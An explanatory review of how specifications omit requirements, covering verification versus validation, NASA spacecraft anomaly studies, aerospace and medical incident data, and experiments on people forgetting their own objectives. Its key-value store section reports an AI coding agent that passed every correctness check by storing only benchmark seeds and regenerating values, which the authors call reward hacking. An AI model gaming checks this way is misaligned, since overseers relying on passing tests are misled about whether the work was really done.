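# Can AI assistants help people find what their specifications leave out?

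## What does it mean for a specification to leave something out?

A specification is a written statement of what someone wants, such as the requirements document for a spacecraft's software, a project plan, a prompt to a chatbot, or the numerical objective that engineers give an AI system to maximise. A person or program can follow the text exactly and still deliver something nobody wants, because the text left out a condition that mattered. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. Language models now write whole programs from short descriptions, so more depends on what those descriptions contain. They can also read a description and comment on it, so they might help people find what it lacks.

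Here, a requirement is a condition that an acceptable result must meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. The intent is what the responsible people would accept or reject on seeing the result. The specification records part of the intent, and no complete record exists to check it against. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle, in software testing, is whatever supplies the right answer for comparison. An omission is a requirement that is in the intent but not in the specification. Since the intent covers what people *would* reject, it can include a requirement that nobody has thought of yet.

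### Omission and its neighbours

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, list four ways a specification can differ from the intent: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. Their example of omission involves a key-value store, a simple database that stores and retrieves each piece of data (the value) by a name (the key). An instruction to build a store that can "put and get values" leaves out the requirement that the values survive a crash.

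Ambiguity occurs when the wording of a specification allows more than one reading. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer will keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another will drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Conflict occurs when meeting one stated requirement makes another harder to meet. For example, a specification may set a strict limit on response time and require the system to encrypt every request, without stating which takes priority. Change occurs when a requirement that was right when someone wrote it becomes outdated, such as a rule about how long to keep customer records after the law changes.

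A coding error differs from an omission because the specification is correct and the program violates it. Suppose the specification forbids "torn reads", in which a reader gets half of an old value and half of a new one, but the program produces them when two users act at once. Anyone with the specification can show that the program is wrong.

These borders are not perfectly sharp. One could also describe the duplicates example as omitting a rule about how many copies to keep. The distinction still matters when searching a document, because a reader can notice an ambiguous phrase and ask what it means, while an omission leaves no phrase to notice.

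### Verification and validation

Engineers check a product through verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that the product complies with its requirements, meaning that it can meet each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Verification thus checks the result against the specification, while validation checks whether the specification matches the intent. Validation can start long before there is a product, and the handbook recommends starting while corrections are still cheap. The things to confirm in validation, according to NASA's separate software handbook, include "implied or inherent requirements", such as that the system should do one thing before another.

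Verification cannot expose an omission, and the reason is logical. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) restates a classic account of correct development by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Write N for what people need, S for the specification, A for the assumptions about the environment and P for the program. A correct development satisfies two conditions:

S ∧ A ⊨ N  and  P ⊨ S

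The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees". The specification S and the assumptions A must together guarantee what people need, N, and the program must satisfy S. Verification checks only the second condition. If N includes a requirement *r* that S and A do not guarantee, a program can satisfy S and still violate *r*. That program passes every test whose expected answers come from S, and it can be proved to satisfy S. If a program satisfies S, verification gives the same result whether or not the program meets *r*.

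Lahiri describes a case in which this nearly happened. The language model GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that everything in the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Yet a function that always returns an empty list meets both requirements, because the specification didn't require every common element to appear in the result. An automated check found the omission by taking examples of inputs with their correct outputs, corrupting the outputs, and testing whether the specification rejected them.

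That check used tests, but it doesn't contradict the logical argument, because the correct outputs came from outside the specification. A test can expose an omission when the person who chose the expected answer knew the missing requirement, or when someone looks at the result and is surprised. In both cases the new information comes from a person's knowledge of the intent, so the exercise is validation.

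Proof is stronger than testing because it covers every possible input, but only for the property being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, use the example of a queue that several programs share. Before proving anything, an engineer must decide which property matters, such as that the queue never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived. A proof about memory does not show that the items leave in order. For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and name the specific properties proved. Machine-checked proofs are becoming easier to produce, so the specification accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, describes security proofs for 123 open-source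 libraries.

### The key-value store and the two gaps

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe an omission that an AI agent took advantage of. They built a pipeline in which agents write an entire custom key-value store from a three-part specification covering the required behaviour, the hardware and the expected traffic. A set of tests checks the program, a benchmark measures its speed, and the agents revise it and try again.

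In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code, and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handled reads. The standard YCSB benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed instead of using real data. The agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a read arrived. The bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so every correctness check passed even though the program did not store the values. A sample specification in the same paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, which is 25 gigabytes of data, and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. Seeds for the same number of keys would take 4 gigabytes.

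Krentsel and colleagues, largely the same group at UC Berkeley, later built a general framework with four terms around this case. Their term "requirements" covers only the recorded part, so it corresponds to the specification as defined above.

| Term | Meaning | In the key-value store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | The recorded constraints on acceptable behaviour | Correct replies and high speed, with nothing about preserving arbitrary values |
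| Intent | What the responsible people want the running system to do | Keep whatever a client hands over and return it later |
| Environment model | The conditions that the evaluation represents or assumes | Values that follow from a key and a seed |
| Real world | The conditions the program meets in use | Values that no formula predicts |

The requirement gap is the difference between the requirements and the intent, and the model gap is the difference between the environment model and the real world. In the authors' view, the store shows both gaps, and they need separate fixes: adding the missing sentence to the requirements and making the benchmark data less predictable. Researchers call it reward hacking when an optimising agent benefits from either gap.

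This case may not really contain an omission. Liu and colleagues' basic rule for such a store is that reading a key must return the bytes last written under it. If that rule covers every value a client might send, the agent's program breaks a written requirement as soon as it handles real data, and the fault lies entirely in the benchmark. Krentsel and colleagues count it as a requirement gap because nobody had stated that the store must preserve arbitrary values. Both readings seem defensible, so the case is a less clear example of omission than its prominence in their paper suggests. The two gaps are often hard to separate in practice.

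The framework also covers the coding error. Krentsel and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when a program passes the tests but violates a recorded requirement under conditions the environment model already includes. A sound proof can close that gap, but not the requirement gap or the model gap, because it takes the requirements and the model as given.

### Why nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed

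To certify that the gap is closed, someone would have to show that in every possible situation, the specification permits exactly the behaviours the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this is not generally possible.

One is that intent is partly tacit: people act on knowledge they do not state, and they can judge a concrete result more easily than they can formulate the rule behind their judgement. The authors cite older literature, including the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge, and their own experience of never having thought to write that a store must store. More recent support comes from *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), in which AI agents wrote tests from written requirements. Information left out of the requirement accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of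 the tests that passed but missed faults, depending on the agent. But in 120 of the 200 tests the researchers judged, the missing information was in project files available to the agent. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers leave things out of requirements, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is hard to put into words. They also describe a shortfall in tests, not the share of finished systems that fail because of omissions.

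Another reason is that people are unaware of gaps in their own knowledge, and they revise their wishes as they see a system behave. Krentsel and colleagues give the invented example of a manager who realises only after an AI agent has paid its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval. The support again comes from older work, such as the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the observation that no contract can provide for every contingency.

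The remaining reason, which rests on argument alone, is that nobody can inspect the program's behaviour in every relevant situation. That would take a complete description of those situations, meaning an environment model that omits nothing relevant, and no one can establish from a model alone that it leaves out nothing important.

Krentsel and colleagues object to letting a program that predicts people's judgements stand in for the people, because a predictor trained on past judgements might match every one of them and still go wrong on a new case. This matters for AI assistants, which are to some extent such predictors. The objection is also an argument rather than empirical evidence, though it is hard to fault as an objection to *certification*.

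The conclusion is limited to open and changing systems. The authors give an exception, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is the correct sum modulo 256, the specification can state that exactly, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to consider. Both gaps close for that property, but they reopen once somebody cares about the circuit's speed or power consumption. More importantly, people may be able to narrow a gap a great deal even if nobody can certify that it is closed. How many omissions a good reviewer finds is an empirical question that the argument does not settle.

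### Three cases of missing requirement

What kind of help could work depends on who knows what.

Sometimes the person **knows the requirement but did not state it**. Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, assuming that any reasonable design would leave some room. The agent produced a store that used all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within thirty seconds of starting the evaluation. Once the team added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent free. Asking "how much of this should stay free?" would have been enough to find the omission, as would a second reader with ordinary engineering knowledge or a search through related documents. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that extra automated reviewers add much when all of them work from the same incomplete documents. That objection is weaker when reviewers have relevant knowledge from outside the documents,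 and language models have a good deal of general knowledge from their training, though less about any one organisation.

In other cases the person **would recognise the requirement if shown it** but could not have stated it when asked. In the refund example, the manager would have had nothing to add if asked beforehand "is there anything else?", but might have objected immediately to a description of an agent paying out several thousand dollars unsupervised. It helps to give the person something concrete to react to, such as a worked example, a prototype, or an awkward case that the specification permits.

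Sometimes **nobody involved knows about the requirement yet**. Krentsel and colleagues mention a system that watches for single machine failures but misses simultaneous failures caused by a component the machines share. If nobody is aware of that component, no interview will reveal a requirement about it. Someone first has to discover it through experiments, deliberate fault injection or monitoring in use. An assistant can suggest where to look. It may also have a relevant fact from its training that the people lack, in which case they can recognise the requirement once they see it.

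The cases describe what people know, but they don't determine how easily a requirement is noticed. The Berkeley group knew that a store should store things, yet the sentence saying so was written only after there was a finished program and a suspicious reviewer.

### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer, whether a person or a language model, finds omissions in a specification. Recall is the share of the real omissions that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's suggestions that are real omissions. Suppose a specification lacks 10 requirements, and an AI reviewer makes 20 suggestions that correctly identify 6 of them. Its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 30 per cent, and someone has to read and reject the other 14 suggestions. A more cautious reviewer that made 4 suggestions and got 3 right would have a precision of 75 per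 cent but a recall of only 30 per cent. The longer list may well be worth the reading time for a medical device, but probably not for a weekend project.

Recall is hard to measure because, outside an experiment, nobody knows how many requirements a specification lacks. Researchers have to construct a list of omissions, for instance by deleting requirements from a finished document or by asking experts what is missing. Recall then covers only omissions that somebody already knew about. Measured precision can also be too low, because a suggestion that is not on the list counts as a mistake even if the people responsible for the specification would have welcomed it.

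## Do omitted requirements cause more failures than coding errors?

How much time people should spend looking for omissions depends on how often omissions cause failures. Some prominent researchers have held that faulty requirements cause most failures. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote in 1986 that "most accidents involving software are due to errors in the software requirements specification". Peter Ladkin, in a 1998 analysis of the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, attributed over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems to requirements errors. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, quote both statements and argue that such claims can mislead.

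Both statements cover all requirements errors, including requirements that someone wrote down wrongly. The narrower question here is how often a requirement was missing and how often the program broke one that was there. Spacecraft records come closest to answering it, because engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) write a report each time a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, and researchers have gone through those reports one by one.

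### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. It classifies 209 of them, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

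Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the human error likely. For example, if a program sent a command in the wrong format, the programmer might have misunderstood the interface specification, perhaps because the systems engineers and the software developers rarely talked to each other.

At the first step, about half of the safety-related errors look like coding errors. In 52 per cent of the Voyager cases and 47 per cent of the Galileo cases, the program included the function but performed it incorrectly. In other cases, the program used a wrong value for a limit or lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. The rest were interface faults, in which the software interacted wrongly with another part of the system. *Specification and analysis of system level inter-component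 communication* puts the share of interface errors in Lutz's data at 20 to 35 per cent, depending on the spacecraft.

At the second step, apart from the interface faults, the main human error was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. At the third, missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that type. The same error can therefore count as incorrect behaviour at the first step and as a missing requirement at the third, so anyone who quotes a percentage from this study has to say which step it comes from.

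If interface faults made up at least 20 per cent, the other faults made up at most 80 per cent, and nearly half of that is a little under 40 per cent. This is a rough upper limit on the share of dangerous errors caused by missing requirements. Missing requirements were therefore a leading cause of these errors, but probably didn't cause most of them. They mattered less for the harmless errors, which Lutz more often traced to the design phase.

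All of these errors were found before the software was in use, so none is a failure in flight. Omissions that testers find are also, almost by definition, among the easier ones to find.

### New requirements in testing and in flight

A decade later, Lutz and Mikulski (2003), in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, studied 326 reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft already in flight. An anomaly was any behaviour that the testers or operators did not expect, whether or not the software was at fault. Each researcher classified every report separately, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Both were at JPL, but neither had worked on testing or operating these spacecraft.

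They found "requirements discovery" in 65 of the test reports and 25 of the flight reports. The term covers both cases where the engineers learned of a requirement that nobody had written down and cases where the software met its requirements but the person watching it had misunderstood those requirements.

| What the anomaly led to | Rover testing (326 reports) | Critical anomalies in flight (189 reports) |
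| --- | --- | --- |
| New requirement, met by changing the flight software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement, met by changing an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Confusion about an existing requirement, met by improving the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Confusion about an existing requirement, with nothing changed | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 25 |

Only the new requirements count as omissions here. There were 38 in testing (about 12 per cent of the reports) and 18 in flight (about 10 per cent). In one case, a spacecraft had a problem when it sent two streams of data at once, and the engineers realised that it must send only one at a time. The confusions could be just as awkward. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. The requirement existed in that case, but people needed a better explanation of it.

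The share in testing held up as the rover sample grew. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) identifies 49 new requirements in 463 reports, or 11 per cent.

These figures look small beside the earlier study's, mostly because the denominators differ. Lutz had started from software errors with dangerous effects, while the later samples include false alarms, broken hardware and operators' mistakes. For a comparison with coding errors, the most useful group is the 44 critical anomalies in flight that led engineers to change the flight software. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, sorted them by what the engineers changed:

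- 15 changes to the code alone
- 11 new requirements
- 9 corrections to the logic of the design
- 2 repairs to earlier patches
- 1 use of a command prepared for emergencies
- 1 fix that the project decided not to make
- 5 cases with too little information to classify.

Code fixes outnumber new requirements here by only four cases, 15 to 11, which goes against the popular claim. Adding the seven new requirements that engineers met through procedures would reverse the order, 18 to 15. But that comparison would be somewhat unfair, because coding errors also occur outside the flight software. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, found that engineers dealt with 45 of 199 critical anomalies by changing software on the ground. Not every code fix repairs a coding error, either. Some of the 15 adjusted a timeout or a filter whose old value may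 have matched the specification. The numbers are too close and the categories too loose to show which cause leads to more failures.

Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had trouble working out its position, so the engineers added software to handle such a loss of vision. In another, both units of a redundant pair failed, messages piled up until the queue overflowed, and the computer restarted. The other four requirements dealt with hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold or an antenna that caused noise in nearby instruments.

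Lutz and Mikulski call these missing requirements "hard" because they involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances. All 11 were additions rather than corrections to wrong requirements. The researchers infer that testing had already removed most of the requirements defects, and they could not see how the requirements process could readily have prevented the rest. Nobody seems to have known about most of the 11. Where a part broke after launch, it is debatable whether the original specification omitted anything, since the circumstances had changed. But parts do break, and a designer can ask in advance what the software should do when one does.

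### Fifty-five incidents from 1962 to 2023

Anomaly reports include many near misses. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* instead starts with 55 known incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused deaths, a lost vehicle, a close call or some other serious harm. Two NASA teams worked on the collection over two years. About 90 per cent of the incidents come from aerospace, and the rest are well-known medical and commercial cases.

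For each incident, the teams answered a set of yes-or-no questions. They answered yes to "Could the problem have been averted by adding some code?" for 22 incidents (40 per cent). In nine incidents (16 per cent), they judged that the project could not reasonably have known about the problem in advance, and called the cause an unknown unknown. Another question was whether the error was an ordinary matter of programming or computer science, such as a typing mistake or two processes interfering with each other. Prokop gives the share of these errors as 16 per cent in the abstract and 18 per cent in the body. The case-by-case table lists ten out of 55 incidents, which matches the higher figure.

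Omissions account for 40 per cent of the incidents and coding errors for 18 per cent, but 24 incidents belong to neither group. Six of those began with a bad command from an operator, six with wrong configuration data, and one with sensor input. In the other 11, the error was in logic that the program did contain, but the teams did not regard it as an ordinary programming error. One of these was the loss of the Japanese space telescope Hitomi, whose software miscalculated which way the spacecraft was pointing. Some of the 11 may well have broken their specifications, which would make them coding errors as defined here. If all of them did, there would be 21 coding errors and 22 incidents with absent code. One incident, an outage of Amazon's cloud service in 2020, is counted in both totals.

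Absent code is also a broader category than missing requirements. When a group of F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in 2007, their computers crashed and they lost navigation and communications. Extra code would have prevented this. Prokop doubts that anybody would have written a requirement to consider the date line, and suggests that a realistic test flight was more likely to find the problem. The F-22's buyers would certainly have rejected an aircraft that couldn't cross the Pacific, so the requirement was part of what they wanted, but a reader of the requirements document might not have noticed that it was missing.

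The most useful part of the study for finding omissions early is the teams' judgement of which problems were knowable. All nine unknown unknowns are among the 22 incidents of absent code. The teams thought somebody could reasonably have foreseen the problem in the other 13. Prokop describes these judgements as highly subjective, and one or two are easy to dispute. For example, the teams count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an unknown unknown, although the first crash had already happened by the time of the second.

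The collection is also skewed towards spectacular losses, because incidents were included for being well documented. A routine bug that wasted an operator's afternoon would not appear, and such bugs may have a quite different mix of causes.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

One of the 13 foreseeable incidents shows how an omission can go uncorrected even when people know the relevant fact. NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, just before it descended to the surface. The lander sent no data during the descent, so JPL's review board could only infer the most probable cause.

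Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and the software was meant to shut down the descent engines when a sensor reported contact. But the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could briefly trip a sensor, and the software stored that false signal. When the software began to act on the sensors at a height of about 40 metres, it treated the stored signal as a landing and cut the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way.

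Engineers knew that the legs could produce false signals, and a system-level requirement prohibited using the sensor data until shortly before landing. But the software requirements did not describe the false signals, so the programmers had no particular reason to discard earlier sensor readings. Their program waited before acting on the sensors, as required, and then acted on an old reading.

Prokop classifies the accident as absent code, with the error arising in sensor input, and as neither an unknown unknown nor a programming error. That seems right, though one could argue that the program broke the system-level requirement, since it did in effect use early data. Of the three kinds of omission, this one belongs with the requirements that people know but do not state. But the people who knew about the legs did not write the landing code. If asked what was missing from their requirements,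 the programmers might not have known, but the engineers who tested the legs could probably have answered at once.

Lutz had described the same weakness six years earlier. In her data, safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, rather than within a team. The causes she listed included undocumented hardware behaviour and a lack of contact between hardware and software engineers.

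### Hindsight and the choice of categories

The account of the lander has an obvious weakness as evidence, because once people know how a spacecraft crashed, they can always write a requirement that would have prevented it. Johnson and Holloway argue that many studies and accident investigations rely on this kind of hindsight. As they paraphrase the reasoning, engineers would have fixed the problem had they known about it, so they must have failed to capture the requirement. By that reasoning, every accident results from a missing requirement, even an accident caused by a typing mistake, since nobody had required that particular mistake to be caught.

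Their example is an October 2002 incident in Australia. About three minutes after a Boeing 717 applied full power for take-off, the fuel flow to its right engine dropped to zero. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had shut down. In one channel, some unused memory had flipped from ones to zeros and failed its integrity check. The specification arguably lacked a requirement to tolerate flipped bits, and the manufacturer later changed how the software filled the unused memory.

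But the engine would have kept running if the other channel had worked. That channel had failed, probably because its circuit board and resistors expanded at different rates as they warmed and cooled, which cracked the solder. Both channels used the same type of resistor, so both were vulnerable. Some intermittent faults had also failed to trigger maintenance warnings. Less than three weeks later, the left engine of an aircraft of the same type lost power for similar reasons. An analyst who blamed only the missing requirement would have overlooked the solder, the shared resistors and the warnings. The manufacturer, the operator and the regulator addressed all three, and none of their measures concerned how engineers write requirements.

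A missing requirement may only begin to explain a failure, since the omission can have causes of its own. Leveson's later work on spacecraft accidents separates the technical cause of an accident from systemic factors, which include the reasons people made the error. For the space shuttle Challenger, the technical cause was a flawed seal, and the systemic factors included poor problem reporting and a safety programme that had little effect.

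Johnson and Holloway also doubt the statistics, and compare two large surveys of bug reports. Boris Beizer examined more than 16,000 reports from software projects funded by the US government, and attributed 8 per cent to requirements. Otto Vinter examined more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded real-time projects, and attributed 24 per cent to requirements. Johnson and Holloway think it unlikely that the government projects were so much better at requirements. They attribute the difference to the classification schemes. Beizer had several dozen categories and Vinter had nine, and with fewer categories, more bugs end up under "requirements".

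That explanation is plausible, but Johnson and Holloway did not test it by sorting one set of reports under both schemes. The projects may also have differed. Lutz and Mikulski cite another study by Vinter, with Soren Lauesen, of 200 defect reports collected in the months after one product's release. About half involved requirements, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause. But they also cite a large retrospective study in which Marek Leszak and colleagues found that implementation defects took up 75 per cent of all effort. That figure measures effort, not the number of defects, so it doesn't strictly contradict Lauesen and Vinter, but the result would be surprising if missing requirements were the main problem everywhere.

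Only some of the 24 per cent were omissions. In Vinter's breakdown, 48 per cent of the requirements bugs were misunderstandings, 27 per cent came from requirements that had changed, and only 19 per cent came from missing constraints, which is under 5 per cent of all the bug reports. Vinter filed about the same share under "implementation", but also 25 per cent under "functionality" and 21 per cent under "structure", and a reader can't tell from those labels whether the program broke a written requirement.

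The 90 per cent figure has the weakest basis. Ladkin attributed it to "a JPL study that has become folklore" and, less certainly, to work by Knight and Leveson. If the JPL study is Lutz's, it doesn't support that figure for omissions. She examined errors found in testing, not system failures, and missing requirements played a part in well under half of the dangerous errors.

Ladkin and Prokop classify the failure of Ariane 5's first flight in 1996 differently. The navigation software, written for the earlier Ariane 4, converted a number into a format too small to hold it. Ladkin calls this a requirements error, because the Ariane 5 specification did not state the range of values that the old software relied on. Prokop codes it as a programming error that involved no missing code, even though checking the number's size would have required extra code. Both classifications are plausible, so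 a total based on 55 such decisions could easily shift by several cases.

Of the spacecraft studies, Prokop's 40 per cent is the most exposed to this problem, because it comes from a question that asks directly what people could have added in hindsight. The separate judgement about what was reasonably knowable reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lutz and Mikulski's results are less exposed, because they recorded what the engineers changed at the time and two people classified every report. But a record of fixes is biased in another way. Engineers can't send a technician to a spacecraft, so they write new software to make up for broken hardware. The fix then appears in the record as a new requirement, although the original problem was a faulty part.

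### Recalls of medical devices

Taken at face value, the best-known figures for medical software suggest that coding errors cause more failures than omitted requirements. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) classified 342 software faults that had led to recalls. The two categories that sound most like coding errors, logic (43 per cent) and calculation (24 per cent), cover two-thirds of the faults, while the two that sound most like missing requirements, requirements (4 per cent) and omissions (3 per cent), cover 7 per cent.

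However, these categories describe the fault in the program, which can hide an omission in the specification. For example, an infusion pump might keep pumping when its line is blocked because the software never checks the pressure. Someone classifying the fault from the program would call it faulty logic. But the programmer may have made a coding error by leaving out a check that the specification required, or the specification may never have mentioned blocked lines. The pump would behave the same way in either case. Lutz's data had the same ambiguity at her first "why?", and she resolved it only by examining how the engineers had worked.

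If logic and calculation faults count as coding errors, and requirements faults and omissions count as missing requirements, coding errors make up 67 per cent of the total and missing requirements 7 per cent, ignoring the smaller categories. The two would be equal if 30 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the logic faults, were really missing requirements. Even if every logic fault were really an omission, missing requirements would make up only half of the total. Misclassification on this scale is possible, but nothing in the recall figures suggests it.

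The teams classified none of the three medical cases in Prokop's collection as absent code. Two were radiation therapy machines that gave lethal doses. The Therac-25 failures, between 1985 and 1987, depended on how fast the operator entered data. A machine from Multidata Systems failed when the user entered data in a counterclockwise direction, and 15 people died. The third case was the BD Alaris infusion pump, whose software injured 55 people and killed one. The teams classified the Therac-25 and Alaris failures as ordinary programming errors and put the Multidata failure in neither category.

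The Multidata case shows how much these labels depend on judgment. Someone inclined to see omissions could easily reclassify it as one, because the fix would have been added code, either a check that rejected counterclockwise input or a routine that handled it correctly. That code would also have closely resembled the input checks that Lutz often found missing in spacecraft.

To settle the question for medical devices, researchers would have to sample recalls, obtain the requirements as they stood before each failure, and check whether the device violated one of them. If it did, the failure was a coding error. If not, they would still have to show that clinicians or engineers would have insisted on the missing requirement beforehand. Otherwise, they would again be judging by hindsight. Researchers could do something similar with JPL's anomaly reports because each one described the problem,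 the analysis that followed and the correction.

### The strongest claim for each industry

Spacecraft records support the view that missing requirements are one of the main causes of serious software trouble, roughly on a par with coding errors. Of the 44 changes made to flight software after critical anomalies, 11 addressed missing requirements and 15 fixed code. In Prokop's wider set of incidents, 40 per cent involved absent code, and missing requirements account for less than that. None of these studies supports the popular claim that missing requirements cause most failures.

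The split is more lopsided in **aviation**, though there is very little data. Of the eight incidents in Prokop's collection that concern aircraft or the notices pilots rely on, the teams coded seven as absent code and none as an ordinary programming error. They judged five of the seven to be unknown unknowns. Eight incidents chosen for their prominence can't support a percentage, but they suggest that when software contributes to a serious aviation incident, it is often in a situation nobody provided for.

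In process control, the automation of factories and chemical plants, requirements problems seem to cause far more incidents than programming errors. Johnson and Holloway report that a review by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, attributed 40 per cent of incidents to requirements issues and 11 per cent to software bugs. It attributed another 26 per cent to hardware failures, about 17 per cent to how people used the system, and 6 per cent to maintenance. Johnson and Holloway do not give the number of incidents, and "requirements issues" includes requirements that were wrong or unclear. If half of these issues were omissions, omissions would still account for more incidents than software bugs, 20 per cent compared with 11, but the published figures don't give the proportion.

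Recall figures for medical devices show only that omissions cause some failures, though the figures may undercount them. On current evidence, faults in logic and calculation are far more common.

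## Why do people leave criteria out, and which techniques recover them?

The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander lacked a fact that other engineers had. But people also leave out requirements they know and care about, even when they have considered a decision for months. Researchers can measure this by asking people to list what matters to them, showing them a longer list, and counting the items they say matter but did not write down.

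### How many of their own objectives people miss

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how many relevant objectives three groups of business students missed when listing them for a decision. They define an objective as anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision. The students first wrote down every objective they considered relevant. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 and noted which of these matched something they had already written. Ticked items with no match counted as missed.

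| Decision | Students | Items ticked as relevant | Already on own list | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Choosing an MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The paper's abstract gives the share of missed criteria as "nearly half", but it was slightly more than half in every group. The internship group was making the decision at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they missed about as large a share as the students who wrote their lists in one sitting.

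People missed objectives that mattered to them. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

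Ticking a sensible-sounding item takes no effort, but the researchers doubt that students ticked items only to look thorough, because they were anonymous and would hardly have given such items high ratings. When the internship students rated the objectives, the researchers added one that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", to test whether they were paying attention. It scored only 2.9, which suggests that they rated with care. The list may still have created some preferences on the spot, but that matters less for specifications, since the intent covers whatever people would insist on once they saw it.

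The exact percentage is less reliable because it depends on how finely the master list divides the criteria. The internship list had separate items for a prestigious internship, a well-recognised company and a better résumé, so one forgotten idea could count as three omissions. The students also matched items generously, which lowered the count. One claimed that "provides an enjoyable environment" covered making networking contacts. The experiments also don't show that incomplete lists led to worse decisions.

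Executives also leave out objectives when asked what their company should pursue. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of a new software company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups, and the executives could correct their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had supplied 14, or 36 per cent. Only one had mentioned being a good corporate citizen. The group agreed that the full list represented the company's objectives. But executives with different jobs may have known different things, which probably explains some of the omissions, along with forgetting.

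### Why an incomplete list looks complete

People don't easily notice gaps in a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed car mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car might not start into branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 imagined cases belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same tree with three major branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they increased that category by only about half that amount. People who were not mechanics did worse.

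Forgetting may explain only part of why people leave criteria out. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree: the missing causes don't come to mind, the remaining labels are vague enough to cover them, or people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The third is a particular risk with a tidy requirements document.

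In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for ways to help people think of objectives they had left out. They asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship, then gave each student a second chance with one of six instructions.

| Instruction for the second attempt | Average number added | Share who added any |
| --- | --- | --- |
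| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| The same request, with a warning that most people list less than half | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, and four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

The first instruction is close to what people usually ask at the end of a planning meeting, and four out of five students added no objectives in response. The warning increased the average number added fivefold. The students rated the added objectives almost as highly as their original ones, 7.23 compared with 7.28.

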